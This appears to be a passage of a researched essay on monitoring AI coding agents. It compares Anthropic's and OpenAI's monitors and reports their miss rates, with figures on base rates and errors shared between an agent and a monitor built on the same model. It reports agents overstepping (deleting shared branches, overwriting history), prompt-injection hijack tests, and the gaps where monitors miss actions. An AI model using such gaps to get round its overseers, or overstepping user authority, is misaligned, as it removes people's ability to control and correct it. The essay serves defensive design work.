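The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Engineers remove the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the result. They tested the checking model on real tool calls, real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

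| | False alarms (10,000 real tool calls) | Misses (52 real cases of overreach) | Misses (1,000 synthetic leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 17 per cent miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't approved overwriting the project's history.

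besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test that focused on this kind of ambiguity. Across 253 actions, the monitor missed 81 per cent of unauthorised actions and raised false alarms on 19.8 per cent of authorised ones. The testers deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The test also shows that the monitor's written rules can miss unauthorised actions. Only 160 actions reached the checking model, and the published figures imply that the fixed rules had already allowed 51 of the 115 actions that were missed.

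Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the monitor did. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it, while the monitor blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at risk. But a decline is to be expected when nearly every request is harmless, as with flight controllers and false flags.

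Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent with the monitor. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

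Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the monitor with synthetic attacks. After engineers gave the checking model more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

OpenAI checks its coding agents before and after they act. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews actions that would take the coding agent outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. If the reviewer denies an action, the coding agent has to find a safer way or ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. OpenAI also uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its own staff's coding-agent sessions after they end. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that this monitor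 examines the agents' tool use and reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

### Changing a policy and explaining a decision

The designs differ in how much work a change of policy takes and in what a person can learn about a past decision.

| Design | How to change the policy | What explains a decision |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Edit a rule or the code for its check | The rule and the action that triggered it |
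| gpt-oss-safeguard | Edit the policy text | The policy and the model's written reasoning |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Edit the principles, generate new examples and retrain | A score |
| Activation probe | Relabel the examples and retrain | A score at each token |
| NEXUS | Edit a rule, or retrain the score | The written finding and the score |

Editing a written policy is quick, but the effects are harder to predict than those of raising a battery's temperature limit from 45 to 47°C. If a developer changes "instructions for making a weapon" to "information about making a weapon", a model that applies the policy may start to flag history lessons. Developers can find such changes by running both versions on past messages and comparing the results, as engineers do with a retrained detector. OpenAI often releases a new model with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns more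 about the risks.

Claude Code users can edit three parts of its policy: what counts as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to allow. They cannot change Anthropic's instructions for interpreting an action. Anthropic later added "hard deny" rules, which block an action even if the user asks for it.

In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose a way to make small corrections to a learned monitor without retraining the system it watches. Engineers would package each correction with evidence that it doesn't cause new errors, sign it and give it a version number. They could then release it gradually and withdraw it if it caused trouble. The design has been demonstrated but not yet proven in practice.

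The written reasoning from a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard is the easiest explanation to read, but it may be wrong. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. A probe's scores come with no explanation. An engineer can see where in a conversation the score rose but has to work out why.

### When the monitor is unavailable

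If a monitor crashes or takes too long to respond, the system it protects can either carry on without it ("fail open") or stop ("fail closed"). Malomgré and Simoens also apply the second option when the monitor is uncertain. In their example, a hospital's AI assistant drafts a reply about whether a patient should keep taking a medicine. If the learned monitor is unsure, or if people have rarely checked its judgements on that kind of question, the assistant holds the reply for a clinician to review. The same written rule could apply when the monitor returns no score.

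A two-stage monitor that fails closed can block much more than usual when its second stage stops working. If the classifier behind Anthropic's probe failed and the system refused everything the probe flagged, refusals would rise 110-fold, from 0.05 to 5.5 per cent of traffic. Anthropic could instead use the probe alone with a stricter threshold, but it would have to test that threshold in advance. If Claude Code lost only its second check, false alarms would rise from 0.4 to 8.5 per cent, while misses would fall.

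Another option is to hand decisions to a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and the session ends if no user is present. This rule covers repeated blocks, not outages. A company that used the same fallback during an outage would be relying on human approval, and in Anthropic's experiment people rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

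Rules such as AgentSpec's can run on the same computer as the agent, so they don't depend on a network connection or a second model, but the program that checks them can still crash. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a crash. If each tool also rejected commands the checker hadn't approved, as suggested earlier for satellites, the agent couldn't act while the checker was down. A monitor that reviews sessions after they end can catch up once it is working again, but by then the agent may have done more damage.

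## Which lessons carry over to AI that monitors AI?

Proposals to monitor AI systems the way engineers monitor power plants rest on an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form: one system resembles another in known respects and has some further feature, so the other plausibly has that feature too. For monitors, the argument runs as follows:

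1. Operators of physical systems write readable criteria for known hazards, add learned detectors for unforeseen ones, and fall back to a safe state.
2. This arrangement suits them because they know many of their hazards but not all, and because stopping usually limits the harm.
3. Companies that monitor AI systems have the same needs.
4. They should therefore build their monitors in the same way.

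In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) expect powerful AI systems to need the kind of caution found in nuclear power plants and air traffic control. They call anomaly detectors a crucial tool for the organisations that run such systems.

A long list of similarities doesn't make an analogy strong. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might have living creatures because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But having a moon does little to explain why the Earth has life. Similarly, it matters little that pump monitors and agent monitors both raise alerts. The argument depends on whether the conditions in the second premise also hold for AI.

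### What the physical industries actually do

The first premise is only partly true. Written limits and procedures are standard for spacecraft, grids and plants, although grids have no safe state to fall back on. But the learned detectors that NASA and EUMETSAT run on live data only advise people, and the evidence that such detectors catch unforeseen faults comes mostly from archived failures. The analogy therefore gives much stronger support for writing down known hazards than for trusting a learned detector to find the rest.

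Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems software brought. They expect software methods to fall short for machine learning too, partly because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights.

A defender of the analogy could reply that this difficulty concerns the monitored model and not the monitor, but this reply covers only harms that a rule can describe. For example, a rule that blocks payments above $1,000 works regardless of what produced the payment, just as a Simplex monitor works without a proof about the controller it restrains.

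### Can anyone list the hazards?

NASA's engineers could list the failure modes of Ares I-X largely from the rocket's design documents. An AI agent that can run any command has no equivalent list of parts to work from. Anthropic gives its coding agent's monitor more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending data to a service the user never named. Many of its examples come from an internal incident log. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server as well. Anthropic also keeps a list of user permissions so broad that they would let an agent run any code, and says any such list "will inevitably be incomplete".

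Some harms don't show in the action. Hossain and colleagues tested their NEXUS monitor on 352 cases from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools. The monitor had an F1 score of 0.591 both with the written rules alone and with the learned score added. If half the cases were harmful, a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.667. The learned component didn't help because it used the same features of the plan as the rules, while the harmful and harmless tasks differed in the user's intent.

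This favours a monitor that can interpret language. Anthropic tried a version of its monitor that received only the agent's tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so the company gives the monitor the user's messages too.

Written criteria can still cover hazards that nobody has listed if they describe consequences instead of causes, as nuclear plants' emergency procedures have done since Three Mile Island. Anthropic names four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is too eager, it makes an honest mistake, hostile text has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. The monitor blocks the action in every case. For example, it can apply a rule against sending passwords outside the company without working out why the agent tried to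 send them.

### When "normal" changes with every release

Physical systems usually drift slowly. EUMETSAT could correct for a satellite's ageing surfaces because the change followed a smooth curve over years. But an AI company can replace the monitored model overnight, and the new one may use different tools or finish in three steps a task that used to take twenty. A detector trained on the old model's behavior would probably flag many of these changes, as NASA's detector flagged the unpinned actuators on Ares I-X. This is an inference from the physical cases, not a measured result.

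Test results go out of date just as quickly. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack an agent with hostile text. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its Auto-review monitor, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded, and with three of Anthropic's models and their monitor, none did. The test used the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic noted could change the results. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues more generally that evidence about one configuration can't be presumed valid after a material change.

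Improving a monitor also changes which attacks it misses. After Anthropic strengthened its monitor, Apollo Research tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

Monitoring a pump also doesn't change how it behaves. But if developers train a model against its monitor, the training can favour behaviour that the monitor misses. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that even without such training, people who misuse AI will look for new strategies, because familiar ones are easier to identify.

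When new models are released often, written criteria have an advantage over learned detectors, because "ask before deleting a production database" means the same thing for every model. The advantage is smaller over classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, since a recipe for a weapon looks much the same whichever model writes it. Written rules can also go out of date. A rule that names a particular delete command won't apply if the new model uses a different tool to delete the same files.

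### Stopping an agent halfway

Whether it is safe to stop an agent can depend on the order of its steps, and a monitor may lack that information. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database by deleting each batch from the old one and then writing it to the new one. If a monitor stops the agent between the two steps, the batch is lost. The same interruption would leave only duplicates if the agent wrote each batch before deleting it.

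A plant's automatic shutdown avoids this problem because engineers design the shutdown sequence in advance. The closest equivalent in software is a transaction, in which the database keeps all of a group of changes or none of them. Version control does something similar for code. An AI company could require agents to work inside such systems wherever possible, which would give the agents a better safe state than a power grid has. But a transaction can't recall a sent email or reverse a payment that has reached another bank.

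Another option is to check the whole plan before the first step, as NEXUS does. This leaves nothing half-finished, but it works less well when a harmful plan is spread over several exchanges. Hossain and colleagues report an F1 score of only 0.5 on such cases for the version that checks one exchange at a time.

Anthropic usually blocks a single action and lets the agent look for a safer way to continue, partly because of false alarms. Its monitor wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of tool calls, so if the errors were independent, a session with 200 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). If every block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would end needlessly. When the agent can carry on, a wrong block usually leads to just one retry.

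### Ten harmful actions in a million

The difficulty of finding rare events carries over to AI unchanged, because it is arithmetic. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) calculates this difficulty for computer security. A small office network might produce a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, a detector that catches all 20 can raise a false alarm on at most one in 100,000 harmless entries, or about 10 a day.

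Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. Even with 99 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, most of a monitor's alarms would be false. It would catch 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 harmful actions a day, but it would also flag 0.005 × 999,990, or about 5,000, harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine. If a person needs three minutes to check each alarm, the company would need about 31 people working eight-hour shifts.

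Better recall would hardly help, since a perfect monitor would catch only one more harmful action every ten days. The company could instead add a second, more careful check on everything the monitor flags. Suppose this check clears 95 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly clears 10 per cent of the genuine ones. The last row adds a third check that does equally well on the alarms the second one doesn't clear.

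| Checks | False alarms a day | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5,000 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Two | 250 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 3.4% |
| Three | 12.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 39% |

The second check cuts the reviewers' work from 250 hours a day to 13, but the company now misses about one harmful action a day instead of one every ten days. The figures in the third row are probably too optimistic, because the false alarms that get through two checks are likely to be the hardest to recognise.

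How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what happens after each one. At the measured rates for Anthropic's two-stage monitor, a million actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms. People could not review that many carefully, and those who tried would soon expect every alarm to be false. But if each false alarm only made an agent retry, 4,000 of them would cause little trouble. A plant has no equally easy way to respond to a false alarm, so AI companies can make some of their monitors stricter than a plant's alarms.

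### When the monitor shares the model's blind spots

Extra checks on an AI agent, like paired monitors on a machine, help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to seven AI safety techniques and seven ways they can fail. A spacecraft's temperature and voltage sensors have little in common, but an AI agent and its monitor may be versions of the same language model, so they could make the same mistakes.

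For example, an agent might assume that a database called "temp" is disposable, and a monitor built on the same model might assume so too. Let *p*₁ be the share of actions that the agent misjudges, *p*₂ the share that the monitor misjudges, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Then

share of the agent's mistakes that the monitor misses = *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₁) / *p*₁).

The table gives the result for an agent that misjudges 10 per cent of actions.

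| Correlation of errors | Monitor wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 10% | Wrong 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.26 | 22% | 33% | 43% |
| 0.36 | 29% | 42% | 54% |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared how pairs of models judged the same true and false claims. The study used 15 open-weight models and read each verdict from the model's activations with a probe. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 when both models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different ones. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted barely differed, at 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent for different-family pairs. With another type of probe, the share was 8.4 per cent for same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent for different-family pairs.

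In the table, a monitor from another family that is wrong 15 per cent of the time misses 43 per cent of the agent's mistakes, slightly more than a monitor from the same family that is wrong 10 per cent of the time does. A company that picks a less accurate monitor for variety may therefore gain nothing.

Other measurements also find that models make many of the same mistakes:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. The more accurate the models, the more their errors agreed, even between companies.
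- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. The usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

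Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of similar judges is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *ρ*,

independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

Adding more judges of this kind can't give a company more than the equivalent of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The models may do better on clearer cases, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people.

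Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. That was about 2.5 times the rate that pairwise correlations predicted.

Most of these studies used questions with known answers, not agents taking actions, so the conclusion that a monitor will often miss its own model's dangerous mistakes is an inference. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to real monitoring, in which models wrote code patches and then rated them. When a patch appeared in a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it, a random working patch had a 99 per cent chance of being rated higher than a random broken one. When the model rated its patch in the same response that produced it, the chance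 fell to 89 per cent.

The effect was weaker for code that another model or a person had written. A company that tests its monitor on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well the monitor will judge its own model's work. Telling the model that it had written the code was not enough to cause the bias, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably remove the bias. A simple precaution is to run the check in a new conversation.

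A check written as ordinary code avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on either model's judgement. A rule that requires approval before anyone deletes a database applies even when both models think the database is disposable. This favours written criteria, but the people who write them have blind spots too, and a language model that writes them could build in its own.

People make different mistakes from models, but that alone doesn't make them good monitors. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor allowed. The testers' misses were only weakly correlated with the monitor's (about 0.09, calculated from the published counts), but the testers added little protection because they approved most of the dangerous commands.

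### Who is the operator?

In a plant, the people who write the alarm limits, run the equipment and answer for the result usually work for the same company. With Claude Code, at least three parties write the rules: Anthropic, the individual users, and the company that uses the agent, which can also switch the monitor off.

A user's rules can conflict with the laboratory's policy. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The monitor ignores such rules while it is on, so the laboratory's policy takes precedence, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Users can also switch modes to carry out an action that the monitor always refuses.

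Suppose an agent publishes a confidential report on a code-sharing site. The laboratory's rules allow uploads to trusted sites, an administrator has listed this site as trusted, and the user asked the agent to "share the report". All three decisions were reasonable, but nobody approved the publication. An auditor could at least reconstruct what happened if the log recorded which rule allowed the action and who wrote that rule. Grid companies must have remedial action schemes reviewed before use. Similarly, an AI company could let users tighten the rules freely but require an administrator's approval to loosen them. This suggestion rests on an analogy and would need testing, because people who find a monitor too strict may turn it off.

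Judging whether an action was authorised is even harder when the instructions come from another AI system. A coding agent can hand part of its work to a second agent, which receives the request where a user's message would normally be. To a monitor watching only the second agent, even a task that no person wanted would look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the request when the first agent hands it over, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user asked for. Before the results go back, it also reviews everything the second agent did, in case hostile text hijacked that agent.
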